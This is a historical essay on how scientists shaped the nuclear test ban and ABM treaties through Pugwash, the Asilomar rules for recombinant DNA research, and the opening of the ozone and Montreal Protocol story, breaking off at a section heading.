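Scientists began their next major effort to control nuclear weapons with an even more ambitious aim than the Baruch Plan's. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars, most of them Nobel laureates, issued the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. They warned that hydrogen bombs threatened humanity's survival, asked governments to settle disputes without war, and urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Governments did not give up war, but scientists began to meet, and some of them later claimed a share of the credit for the 1963 treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

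### How the aims narrowed

The first meeting took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with 22 participants from ten countries. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, that nobody could have held such a meeting under Stalin, who died in 1953. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the participants set out to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with one another and educate the public.

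Over the next few years their aims became more modest. Pugwash's Vienna Declaration of September 1958 still called for an end to all wars, but said that disarmament would require a mutual trust that did not yet exist. A year later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations, and Eaton urged the organisers to endorse the proposal. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, objected that immediate disarmament was unrealistic, and that scientists from both sides could keep meeting only if the group supported neither government. The organisers publicly broke with Eaton in 1960, and by 1962 participants were spending most of their time on technical problems such as how to verify a disarmament agreement. Rabinowitch's judgement that immediate disarmament was not politically feasible has held up well.

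Pugwash became a leading example of Track II diplomacy, unofficial policy talks between people from rival countries who have access to their governments. (AI researchers from China and the West began similar dialogues in the 2020s.) A committee invited participants as individuals. They argued in private for three to five days, then published a statement of their findings. The Soviet delegates had less freedom than the others, because their government controlled who attended and at first hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. But delegates the Kremlin trusted enough to send abroad could also get officials at home to listen to them.

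In 1962 D. G. Brennan, an American arms control specialist, tried to answer a Soviet complaint that arms inspectors would find targets for American missiles. According to his private notes, Brennan (1963), *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, he proposed making missiles mobile and delaying the inspectors' reports until the missiles had moved. He explained this over lunch to a Soviet general, Nikolai Talensky, and later to two other delegates, but none of them seemed to follow. The physicist Lev Artsimovich understood it on the second attempt, called it ingenious but not very important, and pocketed the sketches. Brennan did not expect the idea to reach the official talks in the foreseeable future.

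Such conversations were easier at small meetings. The physicist Freeman Dyson attended both of that year's conferences, a small one in Cambridge and a formal one in London with 175 delegates. Dyson (1962), *Pugwash 1962*, reports that everyone who went to both found the Cambridge conference much more useful.

### The detection network

A test ban was a more promising goal than disarmament, partly because people feared fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the expected eight. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of a crew member. Public alarm grew as testing continued. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958.

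At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to let scientists study how to monitor a ban before anyone negotiated one. The scientists met in Geneva that summer as the Conference of Experts. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor, because their seismic waves could look like a small earthquake's. In August the experts agreed on a network of 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. They estimated that it would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

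They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors. Eisenhower nevertheless announced the next day that the United States would stop testing for a year if the others did, and the three governments began negotiating in October.

The technical agreement soon came under attack. That autumn the United States carried out a series of underground tests called Hardtack II. Air Force analysts concluded from the data that explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that many more earthquakes matched a small explosion in size. Eisenhower's science advisers announced this in January 1959. The analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists challenged the figures, but the Americans took several years to find the mistake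 because the work was so secret.

The physicist Edward Teller, who directed a weapons laboratory and opposed a ban, argued that a country could also cheat by muffling its explosions. He thought muffling could cut the energy reaching the surrounding rock to a third or even a tenth. According to *Russia*, a Time magazine report from the period, the West reversed its position after learning that explosions in caves could escape detection, and then refused to include small underground tests in a treaty until detection improved.

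The Soviet negotiators called the new data a "diversion" and insisted on the experts' report as the only technical basis for the talks. The Americans saw the report as a scientific finding that they could revise when new measurements came in, while the Soviets treated it more like the first clause of a treaty. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned colleagues that the Soviets would see the change as a breach of faith.

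Some American scientists took the agreement on detection as a sign of political progress. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, argued in August 1958 that the Geneva talks had achieved something new in serious discussion of disarmament, so a halt to testing was worth trying. In November the physicist Hans Bethe told the State Department that the Soviet commitment to the experts' plan was a hopeful sign. But he also saw a political obstacle in his own government's position, which made a test ban conditional on progress on general disarmament. He thought this condition unworkable, and the government dropped it within months.

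By 1962 few of the scientists had illusions about the remaining problem. Professors just back from that year's Pugwash meetings told a Harvard audience that inspection was still the main stumbling block, as reported by Bevard (1962), in *Faculty Group Speaks on Consequences of…*

### How many inspections?

Until instruments could identify every tremor, the Americans wanted the right to send teams to inspect some of the unidentified ones. Their formula was one inspection for every five unidentified events, as Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explains in Dean (1963), *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Soviet scientists had said there were at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and on their figures the United States would have asked for at most 20.

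| Date | American position on inspections per year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials privately discuss 100 | "No large number" |
| Early 1960s | 20 | About 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 1963 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Treaty of August 1963 | None | None |

Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but they could not say what share to inspect, because that depended on how much risk of discovery would deter cheating. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that even officials in President Kennedy's administration disagreed about the number of inspections needed.

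In January 1963 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he considered inspection unnecessary and was offering two or three visits a year only for the sake of an agreement, so his number was not based on earthquakes. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The same trade-off between transparency and security had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. The biologist Matthew Meselson had explained it well at the Harvard meeting, where he said that the Soviets relied on secrecy to make up for having fewer missiles. Brennan, by contrast, doubted that fear of espionage decided Soviet policy on inspection.

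Khrushchev had some reason to be suspicious. Kennedy assured him that the United States would not use inspections to gather other information, but in 1959 Eisenhower had privately valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

The two governments also disagreed about what the United States had already offered. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. Dean denied it and said he had asked for eight to ten. According to Dean, Kuznetsov recalled him saying earlier that a "small" number would do, and Dean then explained what he meant by small. No Soviet record of the talks is available to compare with Dean's, so it is unclear whether Kuznetsov misheard, hoped for too much or reported what Khrushchev wanted to hear. Khrushchev apparently believed he was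 accepting an American offer, but Kennedy took his letter as an opening bid.

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, had judged Khrushchev more accurately. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records his prediction in July 1962 that Khrushchev would accept no more than one or two inspections a year, and probably none. Khrushchev offered slightly more than that five months later, but never came close to the American figure. Kennedy and Macmillan were too optimistic about the difference between three inspections and seven, which they never resolved. Their joint message of 1963, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, called it substantial but said it "should not be impossible to resolve".

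### Black boxes

Pugwash scientists tried to reduce the number of inspections needed. At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet participants discussed placing sealed, unmanned boxes of seismic instruments on each country's territory. If these "black boxes" could identify more tremors as earthquakes, inspectors would have fewer to investigate on site.

In his December letter, Khrushchev described the idea as a British proposal that the United States had accepted, and suggested three sites. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves, had not consulted responsible officials and included no seismologists. He also pointed out that all three sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, where the boxes would have been most useful.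 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites.

The black-box idea reached both heads of government less than four months after it was discussed at a London hotel, so Pugwash clearly had access. But informal talks made it easy to mistake the scientists' agreement for an offer by their governments. The black boxes also did not settle the political question of inspections, because Kennedy still wanted those as well.

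### A treaty without underground tests

The treaty that governments adopted in 1963 resembled a plan that John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission and an opponent of a complete ban, had proposed in January 1959. McCone suggested banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the two sides had settled how to monitor them. Dulles thought this politically impossible, because the Soviets could break off the talks and blame the United States. He argued that even a one in a hundred chance that Moscow would accept American terms was a reason to keep proposing a complete ban. Eisenhower offered a version of McCone's plan in April, and Khrushchev rejected it.

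Negotiators came close to a larger agreement in the spring of 1960. They accepted a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which would be halted temporarily. Only the length of the halt and the number of inspections were left to settle at a summit in Paris that May. The chance was lost when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The incident was bad luck, but the summit might have failed without it, since later talks failed over the number of inspections.

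Testing resumed in September 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests in the next 16 months. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more interested in an agreement. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, while the Soviets worried about West Germany getting them. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. He changed his mind after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. American, British and Soviet representatives signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

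*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as the Cold War rivals' first important arms control treaty. It was feasible largely because it avoided the dispute over inspections. Each side could monitor the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans from outside the other's territory, and the American military accepted the treaty on conditions that protected its nuclear testing. Underground tests became routine, and the arms race continued. The physicist Frank von Hippel therefore calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025).

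The outcome disappointed scientists who had wanted a complete ban, but Dulles's judgement shows how someone could also have been too pessimistic. He was right that a partial ban could not succeed in 1959, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that one never would.

British Pugwash (2025) says the 1962 meeting and the discussions that followed influenced the treaty. These exchanges may have encouraged the leaders to keep talking, but the black boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty did not cover. Scientists probably did more for the treaty by warning the public about fallout.

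### The case against missile defence

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began installing missiles around Moscow that could shoot down incoming warheads. American scientists had become convinced that such defences would make both countries less safe.

First, defences would speed up the arms race. Suppose each side has 1,000 nuclear warheads, and one side builds a defence that can stop 200. The other can restore its threat by adding 200 warheads, probably for less than the defence cost. Something like this did happen. According to von Hippel, the Soviets built 64 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States responded by developing missiles with multiple warheads, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

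Second, defences would make war more likely in a crisis. If both sides in the example have defences, a country that strikes first can get 800 warheads through. Suppose this attack leaves its enemy with 250 warheads. If the enemy fires them back, the attacker's defence stops 200 and only 50 get through. Each side would therefore have a reason to attack first.

Many Soviet scientists found this argument strange, since defending one's own people seemed plainly good. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued for Soviet missile defences. But the Americans had time to persuade their Soviet colleagues, because a smaller group of American and Soviet scholars, which participants had begun planning at the 1960 Moscow conference, met alongside the main conferences for years. Millionshchikov came to co-chair it with the Harvard chemist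 Paul Doty. Later in 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who had been deeply sceptical in January, became more sympathetic to the American view. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between.

Other things also changed in Moscow during the 1960s. Soviet strategists had planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, but they gradually put more emphasis on being able to retaliate, which made the second argument against defences more persuasive. Soviet defence projects ran into technical trouble. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, and his prime minister wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington.

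Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each defend only two sites: the capital and one base for long-range missiles. Two years later they reduced this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### How much credit do the scientists deserve?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the most detailed case for Pugwash's influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In his account, American scientists persuaded influential Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, and those colleagues persuaded Soviet leaders. They could reach the leaders because some of them or their superiors knew Brezhnev and the prime minister. Political leaders took notice when a Soviet scientist and a military officer disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1967, and Soviet officials attended a meeting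 of the smaller study group that December.

Some parts of the case for Track II diplomacy have much better support than others:

| Claim about the meetings | Evidence from missile defence |
|---|---|
| They produced new policy ideas | None: the Americans brought the argument with them |
| They changed Soviet scientists' minds | Strong, especially for the head of the delegation |
| Those scientists would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak but positive: some Soviet citizens reached the same view by reading and thinking for themselves |
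| The scientists changed their government's policy | Weak but positive: they had access, but few records show what they told leaders |
| They helped the governments exchange information | None |
| They built trust between scientists | Strong |
| They promoted a solution both governments could accept | Weak but positive |

The main objection to the claim about government policy is that Soviet leaders may have already decided that missile defences would not work. If so, they could gain a prominent agreement by giving up little of value, and they did not need scientists to convince them that defences were destabilising. They could also have heard that argument from American officials. Soviet diplomats did use it in the negotiations, but they may have chosen it because they knew the Americans would like it.

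Evangelista thinks that many people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology, and that none of the leaders' other motives was enough to explain the treaty. If he is right, the scientists' advice may have been decisive. The surviving evidence does not settle which view is correct. The scientists could also have made an already likely treaty more likely. If they raised the chance that the leaders would accept limits from, say, 60% to 80%, their influence was still valuable.

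In either case, the American scientists had chosen a goal that Soviet leaders were unusually ready to accept, but it is much less clear that they knew this. They opposed missile defences because they thought them dangerous, and early in 1964 their Soviet counterparts were still arguing in favour of such systems. Part of the Americans' success may therefore have been luck. The case is also a poor guide to how often Track II talks succeed, because researchers chose to study it as a likely success.

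Historians generally claim less for Pugwash than the organisation has claimed for itself. A Pugwash newsletter (1964) says there is "little doubt" that the organisation's discussions inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a small nuclear force during disarmament. The newsletter offers little evidence beyond the similarity of the ideas, and one of the two discussions it names took place a year after the proposal. According to Kraft and colleagues, Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. They also warn that its achievements are hard to assess because it was informal and many documents remain secret.

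### When politicians listen

Von Hippel argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. For example, people worried about radioactive strontium in fallout, especially after a survey found it in the baby teeth of St Louis children. Scientists with private access to leaders could achieve little without such public pressure. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, pleaded with Khrushchev to hold fewer large tests, but Khrushchev ignored him.

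American missile defence is a second example. The US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents objected. Congress then began to listen to scientists who had been saying the system would be easy to defeat. Congress eventually turned against the system, and President Nixon gave it up in exchange for limits on the Soviet one.

Public pressure explains American decisions better than Soviet ones. Soviet citizens could not put the same pressure on Brezhnev, and von Hippel says that Soviet scientists convinced their leaders after private meetings with Americans. All his examples are treaties that governments eventually signed, so they cannot show how often public concern fails to produce one. Public concern about testing was intense in 1963, but Khrushchev still would not admit enough inspectors for a complete ban.

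That obstacle weakened only under a later Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986 his adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, invited an American environmental group to monitor a halt in Soviet testing, and American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, 200 kilometres from the test site. In 1996 a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature.

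## Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA, 1973–1982

The molecular biologists who proposed rules for recombinant DNA in 1974 had fewer people to persuade than the physicists who had wanted rival governments to give something up for a test ban, because most of the restrictions would fall on the biologists themselves and their colleagues. Laboratories around the world put off the experiments the biologists had named, and the US government turned their proposals into official guidelines within two years. The biologists wrongly expected this to settle the matter.

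### Gene splicing and the Berg letter

In the early 1970s researchers in California learned to splice DNA from different organisms using restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut the same way. A researcher could use it to open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria), insert a foreign gene and return the ring to a bacterium, which would copy the gene whenever it divided. By October 1973 John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had copied frog DNA this way, as Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

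The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or for cancer might infect laboratory workers and then spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to object. In June 1973 Boyer described the new technique at a conference in New Hampshire. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy gave the job to Berg.

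In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter with four requests, which Fredrickson (1991) summarises in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. First, the letter asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. Second, it asked them to "carefully weigh" any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. Third, it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. Fourth, it called for an international meeting early in 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists had never before voluntarily suspended experiments in a new field.

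### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose them, and almost all were leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

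The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. One panel proposed an elaborate classification of experiments with plasmids. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, responded by calling for an end to the moratorium. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked which panel members had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they probably had too little.

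Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted an idea that made agreement easier. Besides sealing their laboratories, scientists could work with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside them. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had designed a safer virus by morning.

On the third evening several lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Capron told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was "a social decision". Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The organisers worked through the night on a statement. The next morning an overwhelming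 majority voted to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the statement as a whole. The new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day.

### Matching containment to risk

According to the regulatory overview *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference had agreed on two principles. Scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The Asilomar statement classed putting frog genes into bacteria among the less worrying experiments and putting cancer genes into a human virus among the most dangerous.

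NIH published its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one with good working habits. P2 added restrictions on access, and P3 required air to flow inwards to keep germs from drifting out. The very few P4 laboratories had airlocks, protective clothing and elaborate ventilation.

The guidelines also defined three levels of biological containment for work with *E. coli*. EK1 was K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades. EK2 used bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million would maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and people.

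Suppose a researcher wanted to cut up all the DNA of a monkey and put random fragments into *E. coli*. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment, and they considered mammalian DNA especially risky because it might contain viruses able to infect people. Under the guidelines, the researcher could use either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. Weaker bacteria could therefore make up for a less secure building. Nobody had measured the risk, so the committee relied on its judgement to classify experiments.

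### Why the proposal was easy to adopt

NIH could act without a new law because it paid for most of the research. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the advisory committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists were likely to comply because they could lose their grants for breaking the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients without authorisation, and the penalties affected his NIH funding for years.

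Few private laboratories used the technique in 1976, so there was no large industry to object. But people had already seen its commercial value. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. When Genentech went public in October 1980, its share price immediately doubled. Anyone first proposing the same restrictions that year would probably have faced much stronger opposition.

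Berg and his colleagues also bore much of the burden of their own proposal. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside his polio experiments. Because they did the same work as the people they wanted to restrain, they had a good idea of what those people would accept. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says many participants also agreed to the rules because they feared federal regulation would be even harsher.

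Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and started again, but NIH learned of the breach only when a journalist telephoned.

### The Cambridge dispute

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, had told reporters that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The hearing lasted until one in the morning. One protester carried a sign that read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

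Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of local residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and watched scientists debate the risks. It recommended allowing the research to proceed, and Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The law largely adopted the NIH guidelines. Other cities also debated restrictions, and in 1977 New York's governor vetoed a state bill on the research.

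### A forecast the organisers could have made

The organisers had not expected any of this. Norton Zinder, who helped plan the conference, said that "none of us realized what would ensue". Berg said they had felt as if they had "just written the Declaration of Independence". Both men said this afterwards, but the record from the time fits their recollections. Baltimore told the opening session that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The final statement was written for specialists and included no explanation for other readers.

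The scientists at Asilomar had also received clear warnings. Harold Green, a lawyer, told the conference on its first day that the government would ultimately decide policy. Capron said that public bodies would insist on a say. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the proposals might end up as legislation. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, called for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. They took the warnings as a reason to agree quickly, but their agreement could not stop a mayor or a senator from holding hearings.

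The Asilomar organisers were too optimistic about the politics of their proposal. They correctly expected NIH and their colleagues to accept the rules, but wrongly assumed that nobody else would want to change them. They had looked closely at the people who would have to obey the rules and paid little attention to others with the power to intervene.

### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977–78. Representative Richard Ottinger's bill would have allowed imprisonment and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, introduced a mild bill drafted by the administration. He then rewrote it to create an 11-member national commission that would license laboratories. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that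 six of the members would have been non-biologists. By March 1977, people in Washington assumed a law would pass and were arguing about what it should contain.

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in July 1975, later estimated that the controversy took up at least half his time between 1976 and 1978. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* attributes the change in Congress chiefly to the scientists' response. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Two weeks later protesters disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences. Scientists who had ignored the bills then began to lobby against them, and legislators gradually lost interest.

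The lobbyists also had new evidence. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous epidemic strain. By then Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who in 1974 had wanted stricter limits than Berg's, had written to NIH arguing for looser rules. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 account hostile to the regulators, says the letter led 137 scientists at a conference in June to write to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Others pointed to four years of experiments without any sign of harm, but so short a record could not rule out a rare disaster. The Falmouth findings were more persuasive because they gave biological reasons why a disaster was unlikely.

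The effects of the lobbying and the evidence are hard to separate because the lobbyists relied on the evidence. Watson had called the rules unnecessary since 1975 with little success in Washington, which suggests that lobbying alone would not have been enough. Legislators had more reason to listen when people who had raised the alarm changed their minds, a reversal Sullivan noted at the time in *Legislative the Laboratories*. But evidence of safety did not address Kennedy's complaint about who should decide. The lobbying probably mattered more to him, since he withdrew support for his own bill under pressure from scientists.

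Supporters of a law also disagreed with one another. Representative Paul Rogers's health subcommittee worked on a much milder bill. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes it as a two-year measure to extend the NIH safety requirements to private laboratories. Senator Adlai Stevenson III held separate hearings and had little sympathy for Kennedy's approach. Some members of Congress wanted federal rules to override local ones, while others wanted to let cities be stricter. The National Library of Medicine blames the failure to pass a law on such divisions. Having several committees involved also made it harder to agree on one text, but there is less evidence that the committees blocked one another's bills out of rivalry.

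After 1978 a law also seemed less necessary. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to apply the NIH rules to companies under their existing powers. His request came after the bills of 1977 had stalled, but it helps explain why nobody revived them.

The scientists then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the political threat to their research. In 1977 Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and he travelled the country to try to prevent what he called "pre-emptive strikes" against the research. That November, after a hostile Senate hearing about the insulin experiment, Fredrickson privately concluded that NIH would have to give up on self-regulation unless a mild law was passed within six months. Congress never passed the law, and the NIH system survived.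 The scientists' fear may have helped prevent legislation, since it was the reason they lobbied so hard.

### Relaxing the rules

NIH found it much harder to loosen the guidelines than to issue them. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have told them how unlikely an epidemic was. But the guidelines included no procedure for revision. Critics demanded hearings and environmental reviews, and the revised version took effect only on 2 January 1979, 30 months after the original.

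Scientists were partly responsible for the delay. They did not want committees at their own universities to second-guess their experiments, so they insisted that NIH make the decisions. They then had to wait for a small central office to approve every change to their projects. British regulators avoided some of this trouble by starting with minimum rules and adding to them case by case.

The 1979 version of the NIH guidelines exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and returned more responsibility to universities. A year later NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Some of Asilomar's organisers then supported abolishing the advisory committee they had asked for in 1974. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the rules again, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the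 committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Berg's opinion of his own role changed as the controversy faded. Asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again. In February 1978 he drafted a new letter, never published, saying that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". Later in life he was proud of Asilomar. "We bungled things," he said, "but we built some sort of edifice." Watson, by contrast, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

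### What Asilomar left out

*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), written for the fiftieth anniversary, notes that the safety protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced similar rules worldwide. Admirers see Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, and advocates of voluntary pauses in AI research have looked to it as a precedent. Baltimore says things would have been "a lot worse" without it. Nobody can test that, but scientists would have been in a weak position if they had stayed silent about the risks and a journalist or a worried colleague had raised them first.

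Critics object that the organisers made agreement easier by leaving out the hardest subjects. At the opening session, Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of the technique from discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but Yi reports that they decided against it.

They also did not discuss money. Berg learned of Stanford's patent application shortly before the conference and worried that publicity would distract from the safety discussion. Cobb argues that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. He is probably right, which means the proposal succeeded partly because the public and most participants did not know about the application.

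The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Even so, debating weapons there would probably have changed little, since NIH could threaten to withhold grants from American biologists but had no similar power over the Soviet military.

A meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 had a much broader agenda. About 300 people from six continents discussed weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and public control of biotechnology. They published 27 statements, each of which needed support from only about 10% of participants. Cobb, who attended, observes that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that a vote could achieve, whereas the 2025 meeting aimed for far more and inevitably fell short. The comparison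 is loose because the 2025 organisers were not trying to write a single set of rules, but it supports the view that the narrow agenda of 1975 helped people to agree.

The decision to leave out the public is harder to defend. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientific self-regulation may protect researchers' freedom for a while but eventually creates distrust. The events of 1976 and 1977 fit this argument, although some opponents would have objected to gene splicing whatever the procedure. Scientists feared that lay people would not understand the research or would try to stop it. Yet when Cambridge gave residents several months and full access to the experts, the residents endorsed rules very close to NIH's own. Fredrickson had similar doubts when Califano added more lay members to the NIH committee in 1978, but later decided that they had helped to calm the dispute.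 These are only two cases, but in both the scientists had been too pessimistic about sharing the decision.

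## Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol, 1974–1992

Pessimism was a more common mistake than optimism in the campaign to protect the ozone layer. In March 1987 the US Commerce Department saw "little prospect" of persuading other countries to join a treaty that year to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. That September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their production and use of CFCs. By November 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996.

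### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1973 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, began to study what happened to CFCs after they escaped into the air. Rowland, in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, explains that the processes that remove most pollutants do not affect them. CFCs barely dissolve in rain, do not absorb visible light and do not react with the oxidising gases of the lower atmosphere. They drift about for decades until they reach a height of around 30 kilometres, where strong ultraviolet radiation breaks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

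Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges from the reaction unchanged and can destroy more ozone. Rowland told Times Higher Education, in *A warm weather warning*, that one atom could remove 100,000 molecules of ozone. He and Molina estimated that one common CFC would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 60 years and a second for 75 to 150, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped.

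### From the aerosol bans to the Vienna Convention

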